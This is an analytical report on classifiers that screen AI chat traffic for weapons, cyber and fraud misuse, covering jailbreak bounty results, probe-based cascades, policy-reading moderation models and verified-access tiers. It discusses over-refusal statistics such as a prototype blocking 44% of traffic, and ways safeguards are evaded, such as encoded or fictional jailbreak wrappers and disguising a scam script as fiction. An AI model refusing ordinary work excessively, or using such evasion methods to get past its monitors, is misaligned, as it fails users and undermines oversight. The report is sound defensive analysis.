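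An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which shows why the researchers needed such limits. To reduce false alarms, they greatly expanded the harmless side of the list, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. A later version for the same group of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and resisted attacks better than the prototype. Better training can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, while moving a threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

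### What the first generation achieved

The prototype had the more demanding test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. This is strong evidence that the prototype resisted universal jailbreaks, but no company could have sold it because it refused nearly half of its users' requests.

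Sharma and colleagues used automated attacks to test a more usable version, trained on the list for chemical weapons. Without the classifiers, 86% of the jailbreak attempts against Claude succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% did (4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*). The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

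The researchers had removed every attempt that failed on a model without refusal training, so the test contained only attacks with some chance of working. The 86% therefore does not mean that most people who try to misuse Claude succeed. In a sample of prompts from the human testers, 14% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 0.5% against the prototype with both classifiers. In each test, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

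The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions. Suppose that 1% of all conversations are about chemistry, and that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of all conversations. If all of those are about chemistry, the classifier blocks about one in ten harmless chemistry conversations and no harmless conversations on other topics.

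### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. An answer such as "about forty grams per litre" means little without the question. In tests with human attackers, this change more than halved the rate at which the attackers found serious weaknesses, but it increased the computation needed for the safeguard by half.

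To reduce computation, they arranged classifiers in two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag only triggers the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers similar safeguards for Google's models, traces this idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a simple first layer quickly rejected most of the picture.

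In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
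|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then second classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusal rate by running it on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that first looked suspicious would have been refused. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation used for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

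The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the side-by-side comparison. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from other differences, such as training, thresholds or traffic, rather than the new design.

The evidence on how well the final version resists attacks is encouraging but limited. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on it over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found between one and two, so this result does not establish that the final version is stronger. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Specialists outside the bounty programme did find some for the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, and Anthropic acknowledges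 one from a bounty programme for the first generation. Still, unlike the 2025 prototype, the final version faced human attackers with a refusal rate acceptable to users.

### Ten narrow classifiers or one broad one

A developer that runs a separate classifier for each serious harm has to count the false alarms from all of them together. In a hypothetical service that handles a million conversations, 100 are violations and the other 999,900 are harmless.

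If ten narrow classifiers each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic and their errors are independent, a harmless conversation has about a 99.0% chance (0.999^10) of passing all ten, so together they flag about 1% of harmless traffic. In a million conversations containing 100 violations, that is 9,954 false flags. If the classifiers catch 95% of the violations, they also produce 95 correct flags, so fewer than 1% of all flags are correct.

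One broad classifier flags 0.5% of harmless traffic and catches 70% of the violations. It produces about 5,000 false alarms and 70 correct flags, so about 1.4% of its flags are correct.

| System | False alarms | Violations caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten narrow classifiers, independent errors | 9,954 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Ten narrow classifiers, identical false alarms | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
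| One broad classifier | 5,000 | 70 | 1.4% |

If their errors are independent, the narrow classifiers catch 25 more violations but raise about 5,000 more false alarms, or roughly 200 for each extra violation. That many false alarms would be acceptable if each violation might lead to an epidemic, but not if the violations were plagiarised essays.

The result depends heavily on how much the errors overlap. A teacher's question about poisonous gases might trigger the classifiers for chemical weapons, explosives and drugs, but the teacher loses only one conversation. If all ten classifiers made the same false alarms, together they would flag only 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 8.7% of flags would be real violations. With partial overlap, the combined rate might be 0.5%. The narrow classifiers would then raise as many false alarms as the broad one and still catch 25 more violations. Independent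 errors are close to the worst case, since ten classifiers with no overlap would flag exactly 1% of harmless traffic.

Overlap among missed violations has the opposite effect. If two classifiers cover the same harm and each misses 5% of violations, together they miss 0.25% when their errors are independent, but still 5% when they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their second classifier agreed less closely than those of two conventional classifiers, and that combining the probe with the second classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two conventional ones. They averaged the scores instead of blocking whenever either was high, so one classifier's false alarms were not automatically added to the other's.

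A second stage can also raise the share of flags that are correct. If it clears 95% of the ten classifiers' false alarms and confirms 95% of their correct flags, about 500 false alarms and 90 correct flags remain, and the share rises from under 1% to about 15%.

Compute used to limit the number of narrow classifiers more than false alarms did. Ten classifiers that each added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model would more than triple it, while ten that each added 1% would raise it by a tenth. A developer can now run dedicated classifiers for harms that would not previously have justified the extra compute.

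### Thresholds that depend on the harm

Separate classifiers let a developer set a different threshold for each harm. The reasoning is simple to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is a violation, *H* the harm of letting a violation through, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless conversation. Blocking does less expected damage than allowing whenever

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*).

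Suppose a developer rates the harm of blocking a harmless conversation at 1 and the harm of letting a plagiarised essay through at 9. The developer should then block only if the probability of a violation is above 10%. If the developer rates the harm of missing a request for help with a biological weapon at 99,999, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. A classifier's score is unlikely to be accurate at such small probabilities, so in practice the developer ends up blocking whatever does not look clearly safe.

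Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company deliberately blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. The company says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since many of them only give users access to requests within the margin, not to the dangerous ones beyond it.

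The formula also shows why the response to a flag matters. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to an older, less capable model. A student who wants to know how enzymes work may hardly notice. This lowers *c*, which justifies a stricter threshold than if the student got no answer. But *c* is much higher for a scientist who chose Fable 5 because the older model couldn't do the work.

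A classifier that gives a single score for "violation" cannot treat plagiarism and pathogens differently. To set a different threshold for each harm, a developer needs separate scores, but not necessarily separate models. Thresholds can also vary by user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

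A developer can use separate thresholds to divide a fixed number of false alarms among its classifiers. If it has ten classifiers and is willing to block 1% of harmless traffic, it could allow the biology classifier 0.8% and split the remaining 0.2% among the other nine, instead of allowing each 0.1%. Biologists would then get most of the false alarms, and they would be right to ask for an exemption.

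### Biology and cyber classifiers on current models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The company had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It chose to refine the classifier after launch because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

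Users noticed that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional drug development without special access.

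The 85% reduction is relative. If the first classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, the new one would divert 150. Anthropic did not say how many requests either classifier diverted or what share of them were harmless. It said the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for recall. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from letting more doubtful requests through.

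The cyber classifier first became stricter. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Within three weeks, it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

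The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is not the classifier's recall for cyber misuse in general. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the change by itself prevented little harm and inconvenienced many programmers. It may still have been worthwhile because it helped get the model back into use, and because a technique that exposes routine work today might expose something worse in a stronger model.

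By September Anthropic had relaxed these safeguards too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. False alarms can thus annoy users and cost the developer money.

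For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifier has become better at recognising harmless requests. The classifier was still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair, from November, as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

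OpenAI also combines stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its quick first classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology at all, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to misuse the model. The security company NeuralTrust says that GPT-5.6 has a first stage that checks for both biology and cybersecurity topics, followed by a model that reasons about whether the content is safe. A topic is easier to recognise than a bad purpose, and flagging every biology student does little damage if the second stage lets them continue.

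GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber capability that the company calls "Critical". The jailbreak tests in its system card were run without the classifiers that protect the model in production. They test the model's own robustness by measuring how often it refuses, so they don't measure how many attacks the classifiers would stop or how many harmless requests they would block.

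### Harms outside the classifier's boundary

A classifier trained on one harm may not detect another. Anthropic lists "fraud and scams" among the subjects outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, unless they involve malware or are otherwise connected to hacking. The classifiers therefore cover an email that tricks an accountant into opening an infected attachment, but not one that tricks the accountant into paying an invoice into a new bank account, although the company might lose just as much money.

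A script for the call to Angie McCaw would also be out of scope, because it contains no code and attacks no computer. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects on this list and does not consider others harmful. Its usage policy forbids fraud, but the cyber classifiers, which recognise threats such as ransomware, do not enforce that rule.

The earlier example assumed that all 100 violations fell within the ten classifiers' subjects. Suppose instead that 30 of them are of a kind that no narrow classifier covers. The narrow classifiers now catch 95% of the other 70, or about 67. The broad classifier still catches 70 of the 100 if it detects the new kind at the same rate as the others. At that rate, it catches more than the narrow classifiers do when more than about 26 of the 100 violations fall outside their subjects. The broad classifier may well do worse on unfamiliar harms,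 which would raise that threshold.

A classifier cannot detect misuse where it is switched off. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had, over 11 months, run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons classifiers. A developer cannot find this kind of gap by testing a classifier's accuracy, so it also has to check which products and user groups each classifier covers.

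Covering a new harm means repeating the whole process, from writing the boundary to setting the threshold. If nobody has yet described the harm, the developer would first have to notice it. Sharma and colleagues designed their method to make the process quick, and showed that they could train classifiers from a different list. But the August revision of the biology classifier took several weeks, even though Anthropic already had a constitution, training data and user complaints.

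## Classifiers that apply a whole written policy

A developer whose classifier reads a written policy can cover a new harm by adding a clause to the policy instead of training another classifier. This only helps if the classifier can apply a rule that was not in its training data.

### Fixed-category moderation models

The first general moderation models covered many harms at once, but their categories were fixed. For the classifiers behind its Moderation API, OpenAI wrote policies, labelled thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and trained a model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy, but infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

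Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model trained to label prompts and answers using a fixed list of risks, such as violence and self-harm. Developers can write different categories into its prompt, but according to *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), it has limited ability to use categories unrelated to toxicity. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven moderation systems and found only three designed to take a written policy as input.

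### From policy text to label

A policy-reading classifier typically works as follows:

1. The developer writes a policy that defines violations and permitted content. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard under which recommending a specific investment without acknowledging the risk is a violation, while general educational information is allowed.
2. Software sends the model the policy and the content together. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks what programmers send to coding agents, the policy serves as the model's standing instructions and the programmer's text as the user's message.
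3. The model works out which clauses apply, often by writing out its reasoning.
4. It returns a label, and sometimes the clauses or categories violated, in a form that other software can process.
5. The developer's own software blocks the content, lets it through or sends it to a person.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes that anyone can download. It is a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding labels that matched those of human experts.

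Hoover and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, trained DynaGuard on 40,000 policies. They assembled the policies from about 5,000 rules and paired each policy with a simulated chatbot conversation. The largest version has 8 billion parameters and can answer with or without written reasoning. Skipping the reasoning lowered its score by only 1.3 points on average.

The main difficulty in training is getting the model to follow the policy instead of remembering which content is usually bad. To address this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that answers in under 200 milliseconds, on policies that contradict each other. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the researchers change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, keep the conversation the same, and update the correct answer.

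To test gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model was right about all of them. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. OpenAI did not state how many policies it used, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that is right about each policy 92.6% of the time would score about 46%.

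Most other studies report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The voice service in the first section, with 31% precision and 90% recall, would have an F1 of about 46%. On two older moderation tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% and 79.3%, only two or three points above the general model. So the extra training helped much more with applying several policies at once than with detecting familiar kinds of harmful content.

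OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It warns that the model's written reasoning may include policy language the developer never supplied, so reviewers cannot rely on that reasoning to explain why the model flagged something.

### Rules outside the training data

Hoover and colleagues tested several models on 543 conversations governed by rules that were not in DynaGuard's training data. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 72.1% on six standard safety tests but only 13.1% on these conversations. DynaGuard's largest version scored 81.1% on the standard tests and 73.1% on the conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, scored 76.9% and 70.1% without special training, so Llama Guard 3's low score on the conversations was mostly due to its specialisation.

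They also trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on different data and compared the results.

| Training data | F1 on harmful content | F1 on custom rules |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Harmful content only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Custom rules only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |

Training on custom rules improved the detection of harmful content by 27 points, although those rules included no safety categories. Training on harmful content improved performance on custom rules by less than 7 points. Training on varied rules therefore transferred well to new categories, but the model trained on harmful content was still almost 12 points better at detecting it.

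Many of the custom rules are business instructions, such as "Do not give discounts". Applying one of these to a new conversation shows that a model can follow an unfamiliar instruction. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of fraud may be harder, because fraudsters try to disguise it.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) replaced the categories of an existing safeguard, Llama Guard 4, with the policy of the social network Bluesky. They tested it on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, which they had labelled by hand under that policy. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model on which Meta based it scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on fixed categories seems to have made the model worse at applying others.

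Shieldstral, a 2026 safeguard model trained to accept different policies, also flagged too many posts. It flagged 34% of the random posts, whereas the human reviewers considered 2.7% unsafe. The general model it was built from flagged about 10%.

There is also evidence for dividing the work among specialised safeguards. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards on 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories. They concluded that one model struggles to learn the different boundaries that different threats need. Their system, which sends each case to a specialist, did better on data from outside its training domains. A developer can add another specialist for a new threat, but it has to be trained first.

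### The "bitter lesson" and its 2026 follow-up

In AI research, the "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argued that the same is true of safeguards. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks such as encoded text or fictional stories. They tested five specialised products and asked six general models simply to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. They also ran Llama Guard 4 on the direct harmful prompts.

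| System | Type | Overall score | Fraud detected | Weapons of mass destruction detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 0.926 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 0.890 | 96.7% | 100% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 0.820 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 0.810 | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0.646 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | Not given | 86.7% | 70.0% |

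General models clearly did better, and the best specialised product, NeMo, ran on a general model, GPT-3.5. But Prompt Guard is designed to detect jailbreaks, so its failure on direct questions is weak evidence about classifiers trained on harmful subjects. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison, and it caught most of the fraud.

BELLS did not give the general models a usage policy, so it tested how they classify harm by default. They did well on prompts about weapons, but on prompts seeking expert advice they detected between 3% and 30% of violations, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 4. A likely reason is that each company chooses whether to forbid unqualified legal or medical advice, and a model asked only whether a prompt is harmful is not told what the company chose.

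*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and found that the best specialised models had caught up with the best general models on ordinary content moderation. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false positives and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3% and took 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection was not statistically significant.

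General models kept their advantage on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests placed in jailbreak-like wrappers, while the median general model flagged 14.2%. Lakera detected 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The specialised systems seem to have recognised the wrapper more than the harmful request inside it. But the two best detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, were both specialised.

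The 2026 study used newer safeguards and tested each specialised system only on its main task. Its moderation prompts were unambiguous examples of familiar harms, which suits models trained on those harms. The results therefore weaken the claim that general models are always better, but they do not show that a specialised classifier can handle a category it was not trained on.

### Whether labels follow the policy

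A classifier can score well on a new policy while making little use of it. If most violations in a test are obviously unpleasant, the model can flag unpleasant content and usually be right. *SingGuard* (2026) warns of this shortcut and notes that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt to it.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for the shortcut by deleting only the rule that a conversation violated. The conversation then complied with the remaining rules, so the correct label changed to "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its label in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's largest version did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules, which should have made no difference.

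Li and colleagues were introducing a competing model, which they report is about eleven times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, but their test still shows a weakness that ordinary accuracy scores can miss.

The deletion test also counts it as an error when a classifier flags content that no rule prohibits, though a developer might sometimes want this. For example, flagging a new scam that the policy doesn't cover may prevent harm. But the same tendency would also lead the classifier to flag a nurse's questions about anatomy after the developer had expressly allowed them. A developer that wants to cover unlisted harms can add a catch-all clause, although Li and colleagues did not set out to measure how well classifiers apply one.

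*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies at three levels of difficulty. The first level had about 16 independent rules per policy. The second added exceptions and conditions, which raised the average to 29 rules. The third rewrote the rules using invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about harm. For each of 1,000 conversations, the model had to list every rule the conversation violated and no others.

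| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When rules had exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the exact set of violations from the whole policy. It did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy. The model could apply most rules individually, but it had trouble working out how 29 of them fitted together. Checking each rule separately, however, means running the classifier about 29 times per conversation.

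Exact matching makes these results look worse than they might be in practice, where a developer often needs to know only whether any serious violation occurred. The labels may also contain errors, since language models produced them and experts checked only a sample. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier would fail on about a quarter of the 29-rule policies, but that is not enough to explain the fall to 2%. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the highest scores are probably out of date.

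The mistakes were often simple. Models treated statements that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if it had endorsed them. They also applied an exception because one phrase seemed relevant, even when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply.

### How wording changes the labels

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) rewrote a moderation policy in several styles while trying to keep its content the same. They had GPT-4o-mini apply each version to requests for music playlists, from a set of 2,115 that moderators had helped label. The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordiest was the least accurate. A version with changed punctuation and a shortened version had almost the same accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but labeled some of the same requests differently. An edit that barely affects overall accuracy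 can still change the outcome for a particular user.

Longer policies helped when the extra words added information. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples, accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. Majumdar and colleagues began with Bluesky's 242 words of label descriptions, then added its principles and a set of detailed rules and exceptions. The rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With short definitions, the models had flagged too much, presumably because the definitions did not specify what was allowed.

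A model can use only so much detail in a policy. In Hoover and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the general model Qwen3 fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions, it never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules, though some of those may not have been relevant to the posts.

One solution is to choose the relevant rules first. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree. Its model chooses a branch and applies only the policies there. It labelled 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly and took 58 milliseconds on average. But if it chooses the wrong branch, it may never check the relevant rule.

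Vague terms can also lead models to apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A more capable model cannot settle such cases correctly unless somebody decides what the rule should mean.

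Examples can supply part of that meaning. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with typical posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and the best model's F1 was almost the same (0.59 instead of 0.60). However, the examples included images, which made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and made GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much to use. Choosing the past posts most similar to the new one as examples made the models flag too many posts.

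*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that relies on precedents alone. It labels new content by a vote among stored cases that are similar enough, and the developer changes the policy by relabelling the cases. This avoids the effects of policy wording, but a new kind of misuse may have no similar stored case.

### The phone call under a short and a detailed rule

Suppose a policy-reading classifier checks the script for the call to Angie McCaw before a voice service reads it aloud. The script has parts for her brother Mike and his lawyer. The policy has one line: "Do not use this service for fraud."

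To apply this rule correctly, the classifier needs the information that Mike has had no accident and that the callers intend to play the speech to someone who will believe it. The script contains neither fact, so a classifier given only the text has to treat a scammer and a radio dramatist the same way, however well it reasons.

A detailed voice rule might read: "Speech that reproduces an identifiable person's voice is a violation unless that person has expressly consented. Stock voices and voices with a verified consent recording are allowed." Under this rule, the callers' purpose no longer matters, but the script still lacks the evidence the rule requires. gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, so it cannot compare voices, and a script would not normally show whether Mike consented.

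The developer's software could add a line stating that the voice is a copy and that no consent recording exists. The rule would then be so easy to apply that an ordinary program could do it without a language model.

A detailed fraud rule could instead prohibit scripts in which someone claims to be a relative or an official, reports an emergency and asks for money, unless the text is clearly fiction or training material. The classifier can find most of these features in the script, including the lawyer's part. But the scammer can get around the rule by adding a title and stage directions to make the script look like fiction, and the rule does not cover new kinds of scam. More detail helps a classifier when it refers to facts in the conversation, but it cannot give the classifier facts about the outside world.

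The developer could add a third label, "not enough evidence", and send those cases to a system that has access to more information. That system might look for an account that produces dozens of similar emergency scripts with different names. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post by itself in their study, and they acknowledge the same limitation, because detecting spam requires information about activity across the platform.

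### Cheap filters and slower policy readers

Reading a policy for every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total compute in some of its launches. To limit this, in subjects such as biology and self-harm, it runs a fast classifier with high recall first and Safety Reasoner second. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users do not have to wait, though they may see an answer before the check finishes.

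In a made-up example, a service runs a filter on a million messages at a cost of 1 unit each. The filter passes 5% of them to a policy-reading classifier, which costs 100 units per message. The service spends 1 million units on the filter and 5 million on the classifier, compared with 100 million if the classifier read every message. If the filter passes on 95% of the violations and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all violations.

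The filter may not pass unfamiliar misuse on to the slower classifier. If it recognises only known subjects and passes on 10% of a new kind of scam, the system will catch at most 10% of these scams, however well the developer words a new policy clause about them. To catch more, the developer also has to adjust the filter or send some unfiltered messages straight to the classifier. A filter that selects messages on a broad subject, as OpenAI's does for biology, is more likely to pass on new kinds of misuse than one that selects known violations.

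### From benchmarks to live traffic

Majumdar and colleagues' study shows how much results can differ between a selected test set and ordinary traffic. The best model, from Google's Gemini 3.5 family, had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and 0.60 on random posts. Precision fell from 0.88 to 0.55, which is unsurprising because about 84% of the moderated posts were unsafe, compared with fewer than 3% of the random ones. Recall also fell, from 0.97 to 0.67, perhaps because Bluesky had already found the more obvious violations. However, the random sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so its recall figure is imprecise.

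Bluesky's own system did worse on the random posts, finding only 12% of the violations, although everything it flagged was unsafe. The experiment is good evidence that policy-reading models can find more violations of known rules in real social media posts. It did not involve conversations with an AI model or a live service where people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

Models can also score well on artificial tests for the wrong reasons. In an early run of the 2026 BELLS study, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of those prompts, and suspected that the small model was picking up traces of the other model's style. After they paraphrased the prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. Waibl and colleagues did not test any system on live traffic. *UniGuard* (2026),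 which introduces another safeguard, warns that good benchmark results do not guarantee safety in open-ended use.

In the experiments with new rules, the categories were missing from the training data, but somebody had already identified the prohibited conduct and written a rule about it. The results show that some classifiers can apply such a rule without retraining, which can save a developer weeks. When the policy does not yet have a specific rule for a kind of misuse, the classifier has to recognise it under a broader clause. None of these studies measured how often a broader clause would catch a new kind of misuse on a live service.

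## Exceptions and access for verified users

A security tester hired by a retailer to attack its website may type the same words as a thief who wants its customers' card numbers. A classifier that reads only those words must treat both users alike, so Anthropic and OpenAI ask users who want weaker safeguards to apply for them.

### Why a ban on a dual-use capability needs exceptions

Some useful work requires the same steps as harmful work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similarly, producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A ban on all such work would be over-inclusive in Schauer's sense, and better wording could not fix this, because legitimate researchers and people planning harm may need the same information.

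A developer can make an exception in the policy, in the safeguards, or in both. The retailer's tester has an exception in Anthropic's usage policy but still needs adjusted access to get past the classifier. A tester with adjusted access still breaks the policy by attacking a stranger's website, even if the classifier doesn't block the request.

Checking users can justify weaker safeguards for those who pass. Suppose 10,000 honest testers and 10 attackers want the same help, and the developer blocks requests when the chance of misuse is above 1 in 5,000. Without a check, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer blocks everyone. If a check approves 95% of the testers and 10% of the attackers, 9,500 testers and one attacker remain. The chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 9,500, so the developer can allow their requests.

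This check turns away 500 honest people to keep out nine attackers. The estimated risk after the check is based on everyone making the same number of requests. If the remaining attacker makes ten times as many as each tester, the chance that a request is misuse rises to about 1 in 950, which is again too high. A developer therefore has reason to keep monitoring people after approving them.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

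Anthropic first offered a single level of cyber access for its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 it introduced three tiers, which also cover Mythos, its most capable line of models for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier allows.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
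| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

People who review their own code or fix known flaws do not need Defense Access. Individuals who apply show a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they have certain security controls.

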